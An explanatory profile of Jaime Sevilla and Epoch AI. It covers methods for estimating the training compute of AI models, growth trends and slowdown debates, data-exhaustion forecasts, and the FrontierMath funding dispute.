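# Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI on compute trends and forecasting AI progress

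## Who is Jaime Sevilla, and how does Epoch AI measure the computing power behind AI?

Jaime Sevilla is a Spanish researcher who co-founded and runs Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that measures what goes into artificial intelligence systems and uses those measurements to forecast what the systems will be able to do. His work centres on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The largest models of 2023 took more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Sevilla considers training compute the best available predictor of a model's overall capability, and most of his forecasts start from it.

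### From a spare-time table to an institute

Sevilla grew up in Torrejón de Ardoz, an industrial suburb of Madrid, and took degrees in mathematics and computer engineering at the Complutense University. In his first year there, he returned to his old school to give a talk on rationality and AI, according to Henshall's 2024 profile for Time magazine, *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*. One of the pupils at the talk was Pablo Villalobos, who later became Epoch's first volunteer. In 2020 Sevilla began a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen. Pandemic restrictions kept him at home, which gave him time to think about where the field was going. He looked for a systematic study of its trends and found very little beyond a 2018 OpenAI post on compute. So he and Villalobos started a table of about a hundred important machine-learning papers, recording the size of each model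 and the resources its developers had used, as Sevilla recalled in a 2024 interview with Filan, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*.

The work soon became too much for two people to do in their evenings. Sevilla paused his doctorate and called for volunteers, and in February 2022 the group published *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, which covered more than 120 models going back to the 1950s. The paper attracted keen interest, and in April 2022 the volunteers formed an organisation. According to *Epoch Impact Report 2022*, the organisation's initial funding was a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving.

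The table is now a public database of more than 3,200 models, and Epoch AI keeps others on chips, data centres and results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists research that goes well beyond counting operations. In November 2026 its staff estimated the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia and graded six leading models on tasks taken from Epoch's own work. In December they published a survey of how well Americans recognise AI-generated images, which found that they did barely better than chance with images from recent models.

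Coefficient Giving still pays for most of Epoch AI's work. The grants listed in Epoch's *Funders* add up to about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch also earns money from commissions and consulting, and its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the UK government and the EU's AI Office. It does not lobby or recommend policies, and it says it cares deeply about editorial independence. But it sells services to several of the companies it measures, and it holds some of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks.

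One of those commissions caused a public dispute. OpenAI paid Epoch to create FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In a January 2025 clarification, summarised on Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* page, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI owned the 300 questions it had commissioned and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them. The complaints were that mathematicians had contributed problems without knowing who was paying, and that a company whose models were tested on the benchmark had access to most of the answers. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla called it a mistake to have told only those contributors who asked, and accepted that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath results. He promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access and name the funder before release.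 The dispute did not involve Epoch's compute database, but it is a reason to check who paid for a given piece of Epoch's work.

Governments are among the database's main users. The Dutch government's policy paper on generative AI and an international scientific report on AI safety commissioned by the UK government both cite Epoch. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 placed extra requirements on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Sevilla told Filan that he did not know how officials had picked the number, but had "a big suspicion" that they had looked at Epoch's data. No model had yet reached 10^26, and companies might plausibly get there within a year, which made it a natural threshold. Nobody who drafted the order has confirmed Sevilla's suspicion in these accounts. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation who belonged to Epoch's founding group, told Henshall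 that the database had been invaluable to policymakers working on such thresholds. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The EU's AI Act, which sets its own compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, remains law.

### What training a model involves

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Before training, developers collect text and split it into tokens, which average about four fifths of an English word. In the first stage, pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token, works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Repeating this over trillions of tokens gives the model its command of language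 and much of its factual knowledge.

After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers address this with post-training, in which they train the model further on examples of good answers and on human judgments of which of two answers is better. They also add particular skills, such as coding or using tools. Many developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the software rewards successful attempts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by the Llama team at Meta, describes pre-training and post-training for a model with 405 billion parameters, pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of text.

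In Hear This Idea's *Jaime Sevilla on Trends in Machine Learning* (2023), Sevilla divides the inputs to this process into compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the number of operations that training takes. Data covers both the amount of text and its quality. Algorithms are the accumulated know-how for combining the other two, and a better design reaches the same performance with fewer operations. The categories overlap somewhat because each extra token of data takes extra operations to process, so a bigger training set also increases compute. Compute has the practical advantage that the same unit applies to a 1950s program and a current chatbot. Sevilla told Filan that regulators also like compute because people can be denied access to it.

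### Two ways to estimate training compute

Some developers publish the number of operations. When they do not, Epoch estimates it using two main methods, which it took from OpenAI's 2018 post and developed in more detail.

The hardware method starts from the machines:

**training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of one chip × share of peak speed achieved**

The last factor is needed because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or from other chips. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Epoch AI's *Estimation* works through the case of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI stated that training the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. A V100 can perform 125 trillion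 operations a second in the 16-bit number format. A day has 86,400 seconds. With 30% of peak speed, the sum is

2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

OpenAI supplied the chip-days. Epoch assumed the 30%. It also assumed the faster number format, because a large company in 2020 would probably have used it.

Counting operations needs no knowledge of the machines. For most language models it comes down to a short rule:

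**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Sevilla and his colleagues derive the six in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. In the forward pass, when the model makes a prediction, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. The backward pass takes about four more, which brings the total to six. For each layer, the software must calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and on its inputs, which it needs to carry the calculation back to the previous layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass. If developers train on the same text more than once, every repetition counts. In "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token, only the active part counts.

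For Meta's large Llama model the rule gives

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is the figure Meta itself reports.

Public figures also allow the hardware method to be tried on the same model. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's training figures for the whole family, lists 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The chip's peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second in the relevant format, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting. Running constantly at that speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The estimate falls to 3.3 × 10^25 at 30% of peak and 5.5 × 10^25 at 50%. Meta's figure lies inside that range and implies that the chips averaged about 35% of peak. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed a rate between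 30% and 50% would have come within a factor of 1.5 of Meta's figure.

Sevilla told Hear This Idea that his team had used both methods on some of its models to check that the results agreed. When there is enough information to use either method, Epoch prefers to count operations, because the hardware method nearly always requires guessing what share of its peak speed the hardware reached.

### Gemini Ultra and the problem of secrecy

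Google released Gemini Ultra, then one of the largest language models, without the details that either method requires. Sevilla told Filan that Epoch still produced an estimate. The team first made a hardware estimate by guessing how many of its own AI chips, called TPUs, Google had probably used and for how long.

Then they worked backwards from Gemini's test results. Google had published its scores on a series of benchmarks, and Epoch already had scores on each of them from other models whose compute it knew or had estimated. Bigger models tend to do better, so the team could extrapolate from the older models to estimate how much compute normally goes with a score like Gemini's. Epoch has since made this a standard procedure. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute and reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. For Gemini Ultra the two methods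 gave similar answers, and Epoch settled on about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Sevilla said the figure could be off by a factor of five.

That margin runs from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26, which includes the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order, so an official could not have used the estimate to decide whether the order applied to Gemini Ultra. The error matters much less for long-run trends, because a factor of five is only a little more than one year's growth at the 4x a year Sevilla quoted to Filan.

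Estimating compute from benchmark scores gives too high a figure for a company with better algorithms or cleaner data, because its model scores higher with the same number of operations. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency, but that requires judging the efficiency of a model whose design is secret. Using compute figures inferred from test scores as evidence that compute raises test scores would also be circular, so Epoch tells users of the database to leave them out of any such analysis.

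Each database entry carries a confidence label that states how far off the true value might be, with 90% probability:

| Label | Margin either way | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | developer reports the figure, or nearly everything needed to calculate it |
| Likely | factor of 10 | some important details are ambiguous |
| Speculative | factor of about 31 | plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

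Epoch gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as an example of a speculative entry. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which Sevilla wrote with Edu Roldán in 2024, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, based on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run.

More and more of the important entries are of this kind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 1 Research Development* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most compute-intensive systems. The two main methods need those numbers. Across AI developers more broadly, the average score on a yearly openness index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026). As a result, the data are now weakest for the models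 that matter most to a forecast of the frontier, while small academic models remain well documented.

Sevilla told Filan that he found the secrecy sad but understandable "to a point", since the figures are useful to competitors. Epoch has asked researchers to publish their compute routinely, in an opinion piece announced in *Please Report Your Compute*. It has also begun to estimate developers' total computing capacity, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates for five leading companies. These totals limit how much compute a company could have used for one model, but they don't show how it divided its chips between training, research and serving customers.

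Post-training compute is also hard to estimate. The rule of six works well when a model trains on a fixed body of text, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of the text itself, and outsiders seldom know how much. In Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025), Sevilla and three colleagues pointed out that developers had been scaling up this kind of training much faster than pre-training. An estimate based only on pre-training text therefore misses a growing part of the total.

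### Main interviews

Sevilla has explained his forecasts at length in four podcast interviews:

- **2022:** Towards Data Science's *Projecting AI progress from compute trends*, on the first compute paper and what it implied for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.
- **March 2023:** Hear This Idea, on trends in compute, data and algorithms.
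- **October 2024:** AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, with Daniel Filan as host, on the limits to scaling and when AI might take over scientific work from people.
- **4 September 2025:** "Forecasting AI progress until 2040", a conversation with his colleague Yafah Edelman on Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*.

Epoch AI's page on Sevilla has two entries for 2026, both newsletters he co-wrote. The January one is about whether AI companies can become profitable, and the May one is about a possible shortage of compute.

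## How fast did he expect training compute to grow, and how fast has it grown?

Since 2022, Sevilla has estimated that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, and the largest training runs stayed close to that rate until mid-2025. Growth since then is less clear. AI companies have built enough capacity to continue at the same pace, but in the second half of 2026 the largest run on Epoch's public record was still one from July 2025.

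### The three eras

For the 2022 paper, the group that became Epoch AI plotted the training compute of 123 milestone systems against their publication dates on a logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line. Then they fitted separate lines to different periods and groups:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19, all types | 21.3 months | 1.5x |
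| 2010–2022 | 72 regular-scale | 5.7 months | 4.3x |
| September 2015–2022 | 16 large-scale | 9.9 months | 2.3x |

Before 2010, training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sevilla told Hear This Idea that the growth in those decades came from better computers, not from researchers spending more on training. After 2010, neural networks such as the image-recognition system AlexNet began to beat every rival method, and researchers started buying more chips as well as better ones.

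The large-scale group begins in late 2015 with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. By then, big companies were training some systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of the same date. The often-quoted doubling time of six months therefore describes ordinary systems. Training compute for the largest systems, which matter most for forecasting the frontier, doubled only every ten months. With only 16 systems in the group, the slower growth may be noise. Sevilla and his co-authors sorted the systems by intuition, justified the split afterwards with a statistical threshold, and wrote that they were not confident in it. When they looked only at record-setting systems, they found equally fast growth before and after September 2015.

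The split helped explain why earlier analysts had disagreed so widely. In a 2018 post covering 15 systems, OpenAI found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than elevenfold a year. Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had since stalled, because GPT-3 in 2020 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Each had assumed a single trend, which looks very steep from the small systems of 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and almost flat from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3.

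### The 2024 revision

By May 2024 Sevilla and Edu Roldán had three times as many compute estimates. In their update for Epoch AI, they dropped the old large-scale category and defined a frontier model as one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They found that training compute for notable models of all sizes had grown 4.1x a year since 2010. For frontier models, it had grown 5.3x a year over the whole period, but only about 4.2x a year after 2018. They recommended 4–5x a year as a summary of the recent trend and a baseline for forecasts.

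Sevilla and Roldán left two outliers, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, out of the frontier figure because they used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers recent frontier growth to 3.3x a year. Sevilla and Roldán suggested that growth slowed around 2018 because early experiments had been small compared with the available hardware, which let them grow quickly. Runs above about 10^22 FLOP then began to require large dedicated clusters. They were not confident in this explanation either.

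They also checked the rate against the biggest models. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If compute had grown 4x a year from there, GPT-4 would have taken 1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 and Gemini Ultra 4 × 10^25 that December. At 5x a year, they would have taken 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. Epoch's estimates for the two models, 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, fall in between.

This test is weaker than it looks, because both models were in the data used to estimate the rate. With only the data from before GPT-3, Sevilla and Roldán would have had to pick a rate between 3x and 7x. Those rates would put the largest model of December 2023 between 1.4 × 10^25 and 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, a twentyfold range.

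### Where the growth comes from

Sevilla recommends dividing the growth among its causes in orders of magnitude, because growth rates multiply while their logarithms add. Growth of 4x a year is 0.6 orders of magnitude. He told Filan that the performance a dollar buys, at a fixed number precision, had improved by about 35% a year, or 0.13 orders of magnitude. Better chips therefore account for only about a fifth of the growth. Longer training runs also contributed, as the typical length rose from about one month in 2017 to three months in 2024. So did the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let the same chip do about twice as many operations a second. Sevilla thinks the most important cause is that companies spend far more.

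Cost data support him. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had risen 2.4x a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0x to 3.1x. Multiplying by the 35% hardware gain gives compute growth of 3.2x a year, with a range of 2.7x to 4.2x. Lower precision could account for much of the remaining gap to 4x. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports training costs rising 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar rising 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying these gives 5.2x a year, close to the dashboard's figure of 5x for compute growth at the frontier.

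Later analyses credited longer runs with more of the growth in training compute than Sevilla had. Epoch AI attributes 40–48% of recent frontier growth to larger numbers of chips, depending on how many models count as the frontier, and about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training. Companies have good reasons not to keep lengthening runs, though they can keep buying chips.

### Why the line is straight, and why runs do not last for years

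Sevilla told Filan that a ten-year training run would do much worse than one started in the final year with better chips and methods. He compared it to the sequencing of human DNA, where he recalled that a project that started later with better technology overtook one that had been going for many years.

His own figures give a rough idea of the best length. He put algorithmic progress at about 3x a year, which together with a 35% hardware gain means that a cluster of a given price does about four times as much useful work with each year's delay. Suppose a developer wants the best model by a fixed date and must settle its chips and methods when the run begins. The result of a run lasting T years is then proportional to

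**T × 4^(−T)**

This comes to 0.25 for both a six-month run and a one-year run, with a peak between eight and nine months. A developer who waits six months and then trains for six does as well as one who trains all year. For a ten-year run it is about 0.00001. In practice developers can change some methods midway, which makes long runs a little less inefficient, but crashes and power failures make them harder. Sevilla thought a run of more than a year would be technically very challenging. In 2024 he expected runs to grow to two or perhaps three times the typical 100 days.

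Sevilla is less sure why spending rises so steadily, and told Filan that the question keeps him awake at night. One of his guesses draws on an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described scaling as something of an art. A company that enlarges its models step by step learns which techniques still work at each size, and doesn't risk a fortune on a run that fails. Sevilla's other guess is that companies save money by waiting, because the same model will be much cheaper to train later. Both reasons would discourage companies from scaling up suddenly, but neither explains why the rate should be 4x a year rather than 2x or 10x.

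Epoch dates each model by its public release, because outsiders seldom know when training began. Using release dates also hides some irregularity. Sevilla thought that models that companies had not yet released might be two to four times larger than those already out.

### Forecasts from 2023 and 2024

In the 2023 interview, Sevilla described a deliberately simple projection, which assumed that hardware would keep improving at its past rate and that spending would grow until companies could not afford more. He projected that training compute would grow by about five orders of magnitude in ten years, one fewer than if the trend of doubling every six months continued. He put the largest models at around 10^24 FLOP, which would lead to 10^29 in 2033. That starting point was too low, because GPT-4, released the same month as the interview, took about 20 times as much compute by Epoch's later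 estimate.

Sevilla agreed with his interviewer that such growth had to slow at some point, because it would eventually demand more resources than the whole economy has. He thought the limit would come from chips, which are physical objects that take time to make. With Filan in 2024 he estimated how many there were. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips, was producing about a million top-end H100s a year. Each performs about 10^15 operations a second, and 100 days contain about 10^7 seconds:

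10^6 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 10^7 seconds = 10^28 FLOP.

This is an upper limit because it assumes that one developer gets every chip and runs it at peak speed. Large runs achieve 30–50% of peak speed, which lowers the figure to 3–5 × 10^27.

When asked how the limit would change by 2030, Sevilla noted that Nvidia's chips used only about 5% of TSMC's advanced production. He thought a tenfold increase was plausible, which would allow about 10^29 FLOP, and that stockpiles and better chips might raise this to 10^30. The immediate obstacles were the machines that package processors together with memory, and the supply of that memory. Lithography machines might become the obstacle in the longer run, since only the Dutch company ASML makes them at the required level. He also suspected that TSMC feared committing too much to a market that might turn out to be a fad.

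He told Filan that Epoch was still studying the question. Its full answer, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, appeared in August 2024, shortly before the interview did. There Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Three of its limits are physical:

| Limit | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
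|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, network of US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Latency | n/a | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency sets a minimum time for training because each step has to finish before the next can begin, and signals take time to pass through the model's layers and between chips. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra text improves the model very little. The fourth limit in Epoch's analysis was the supply of training data, which was very uncertain and allowed between 6 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

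Epoch expected power to run short first. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take about 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch assumed that by 2030 chips would be four times as energy-efficient, that 8-bit numbers would double the efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these assumptions cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. If the run lasted only 72 days, as Meta's did, it would need about 17 gigawatts. All US data centres drew about 20 gigawatts on average at the time.

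### The slowdown debate

Sevilla and Yafah Edelman also focused on the length of training runs in a discussion Epoch AI published in September 2025. Edelman thought growth had probably already dropped below 5x a year and would slow further. She argued that companies want to release products quickly and still have months of work to do on a model after pre-training, so she expected runs to settle at three to six months. Without the contribution from longer runs, growth would be 2.5–3x a year. That agrees with the estimate that longer runs account for a third of the 5x growth, measured in orders of magnitude, since removing that third leaves 2.9x.

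Sevilla objected that companies were building giant clusters specifically to train giant models, and gave xAI's site in Memphis as an example. Edelman replied that xAI had used about 80,000 chips for its model Grok 3, when the site held between 100,000 and 200,000. She said developers could keep up 5x growth for a couple of years by using whole clusters, but she didn't expect them to. Sevilla said this moved him somewhat towards her view.

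Even so, the two agreed on 10^29 FLOP for the largest run by the end of the decade, and described it as a thousand times the size of current runs. That forecast is compatible with Edelman's slowdown to 2.5–3x a year, but only at the upper end of the range, which would multiply compute by 100 to 240 in five years. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 10^29 from there is a 200-fold rise, which takes 2.9x a year for five years. A thousandfold rise would take 4x a year, and most of the difference arises because their comparison starts from about 10^26 FLOP.

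Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, released the same month, forecast with more confidence that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy would probably keep growing exponentially to 2030. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay from outside Epoch, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. It estimates that repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years.

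### What the largest runs have used since 2023

Grok 4 is the largest known training run in a data summary that Epoch AI published in the second half of 2026. Its estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 25 times the estimate for GPT-4, which came 28 months earlier, so training compute grew about 4.0x a year between the two. If the ratio of the estimates is wrong by a factor of three, the true rate could be as low as 2.5x or as high as 6.4x a year. Epoch's fit to a larger group of frontier language models shows growth of 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4x to 6x, and a total increase of about 10,000-fold.

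However, the largest models were often not the best ones. In their September 2025 newsletter for Epoch AI, Sevilla and his colleagues noted that most leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern.

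According to the newsletter, the change came from reinforcement learning for reasoning, which developers learned to scale up around September 2024. Until then, most language models had received about 100 times as much pre-training as post-training. With the new methods, a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. As a rough illustration, the newsletter says that a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training would match an earlier one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, training data and time, while Anthropic was ahead in coding. OpenAI therefore post-trained a smaller model as far as it could.

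Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller, OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to the newsletter.

Sevilla and his colleagues expected the dip to be brief because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. Developers could then increase it only by increasing total training compute. They predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's summary of its data gives no compute figure for GPT-6 to check this against. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects statements about the model, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, speaking in March 2026 about a new model then in training at the company's large site in Abilene, Texas. The page describes that model as likely to be GPT-6. The size of the site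 makes the prediction plausible but does not confirm it.

The public estimates also don't show whether Edelman's slowdown has arrived. Starting from Grok 4, growth of 5x a year would lead to a run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, and growth of 2.5–3x a year would lead to one of about 2 × 10^27. Epoch's summary includes neither, which might mean that growth stopped, or only that companies no longer publish enough for anyone to tell. The 5x trend line doesn't help much, because one slow year hardly changes a line fitted to six years of data.

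### Data centres and the competition for chips

Outsiders can observe data centres more easily than training runs. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a June 2026 finding that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. The largest known site in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with an estimated capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s. In a 2024 thought experiment, Sevilla put a whole year's H100 production into one data centre, which he said would take magic. Colossus 2 exceeded that capacity two years later. It could perform about 4–6.5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days at 30–50% of peak speed, enough for a training run on the 5x trend if its owner used the site for nothing else.

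Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP a month, again using Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. But Meta's Hyperion, the next site that Epoch names as larger than Colossus 2, should not reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents until January 2028. If nothing bigger opens first, record capacity will by then be doubling about every 11 months instead of every seven.

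Worldwide, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Leading developers can grow faster than this for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of it at the end of 2025. If a company started with an eighth of the total and its compute grew 4x a year while the world's grew 2.5x, it would hold about half after three years. Soon after that, it could grow no faster than the supply of chips. Money has not yet been the obstacle. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch's earlier projection.

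Training also competes with inference for the same chips. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Sevilla found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A developer that cannot serve all its paying customers has a reason to keep its next training run small. Efficiency gains have relieved some of this pressure. Epoch estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while the computing power of the chips had grown 2.6x.

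## Was he right about training data running out, and how much do better algorithms add?

Sevilla and his colleagues forecast in 2022 that AI developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. Training did not stall, and in 2024 they moved the date to about 2028, which may still prove right. Sevilla also estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, which remains a fair middle estimate for pre-training. But later experiments suggest that much of this gain comes from better data, and that part of it appears only in large training runs.

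### Two forecasts of when the text runs out

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared how much text developers trained on with how much existed. The largest training sets held about 2 trillion words in October 2022 and were doubling every 16 months. High-quality text, meaning text that had passed a filter such as editing, peer review or readers' upvotes, came to about 9 trillion words and was growing 4–5% a year. At those rates, the largest training sets would exceed the supply of high-quality text in about three years. For lower-quality text, such as ordinary social media posts, the paper's estimate was between 2030 and 2050.

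Sevilla gave less exact dates when he presented the study to Hear This Idea in 2023, saying he expected the good text to run out within the decade and the rest in the next one. He also mentioned a rough calculation that a child hears about 140 million words before adulthood, while the largest models needed about a trillion. He concluded that machines could learn from far less text, though he granted that people learn from more than words.

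According to Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, the first study assumed a roughly even mix of web pages and curated material such as books and scientific papers, which gave a total of about 10 trillion tokens. Researchers had since learned to make better use of their data and to train on the same sources several times, Fortune (2024) reported. The revised 2024 paper therefore counted the whole public web, with adjustments for quality and repetition. Filan summarised the result as about 300 trillion usable tokens. The paper projects 400 trillion by the time models use all of it, most likely in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

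Meta's smaller Llama 3 models had already cast doubt on the first estimate. According to the revised paper, Meta trained them on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words. The 2022 paper's central estimate was 9 trillion words of high-quality text.

### From tokens to compute

Sevilla worked out for Filan how large a model the public web could support. He used a rule from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla, which asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. The best results came with about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 400 trillion tokens are enough for 20 trillion parameters, and the rule of six gives

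6 × (4 × 10^14 tokens) × (2 × 10^13 parameters) ≈ 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

A year's production of H100 chips would have allowed only about 10^28 FLOP. Sevilla concluded that compute, not data, was the "taut" constraint in 2024. Software engineers had put together some of the main public datasets more or less in their free time, and he thought that if companies had more chips "they would find ways of gathering the necessary data". He allowed for some exceptions, since companies might lose the right to train on public text and already wanted more material on particular skills such as coding.

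Under the Chinchilla ratio, compute rises with the square of the number of tokens. The 2 × 10^29 FLOP run that Epoch thought feasible by 2030 would need about 800 trillion tokens, twice the supply. So Epoch had already assumed in its compute forecast that developers would find something besides public text.

The text may also run out much sooner than the calculation suggests. Many developers "overtrain", which means they train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that fivefold overtraining would use up the public web a year earlier, in a training run of only 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Patel and Han (2026) estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that frontier models are overtrained by up to 100-fold. With 100-fold overtraining, 400 trillion tokens would be enough only for a run of about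 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. A company could already have used up the public web without outsiders knowing, because the leading companies no longer publish token counts.

### Ways round a shortage

Sevilla thought that images and video might triple the supply of data. Three times the data supports nine times the compute, or about one order of magnitude, which he said would allow a couple more years of scaling. The 2024 paper also considered private text. Text from messaging apps and closed social networks could raise the total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but using it would delay the shortage by only about 18 months and would gravely violate users' privacy. Paying people to write would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

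Models can write much faster. Sevilla told Filan that OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in 2024, enough to match the indexed web in ten years. But training on such synthetic text can make a model worse, an effect called model collapse. A model reproduces human writing imperfectly and loses some of its variety, so a second model trained on its output has less variety to learn from. Villalobos and colleagues write that repeating this makes the output more and more uniform and unrealistic. Mixing in human text reduces the damage. Sevilla thought nobody yet understood the problem well, and expected companies to work hard on it once they needed to.

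Collapse is less of a threat when a computer can check the answers. If a program runs the code or verifies the proof, developers can train only on what works, so the new data contain information the model did not supply. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned from synthetic geometry problems alone. Villalobos, Sevilla and their co-authors considered synthetic data one of the most promising ways around a shortage, but they doubted whether this success would carry over to ordinary language, which is much harder to check.

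### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became the main new source of progress. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. Part of the difference comes from the extra compute reasoning models use on each answer, rather than from the new training data.

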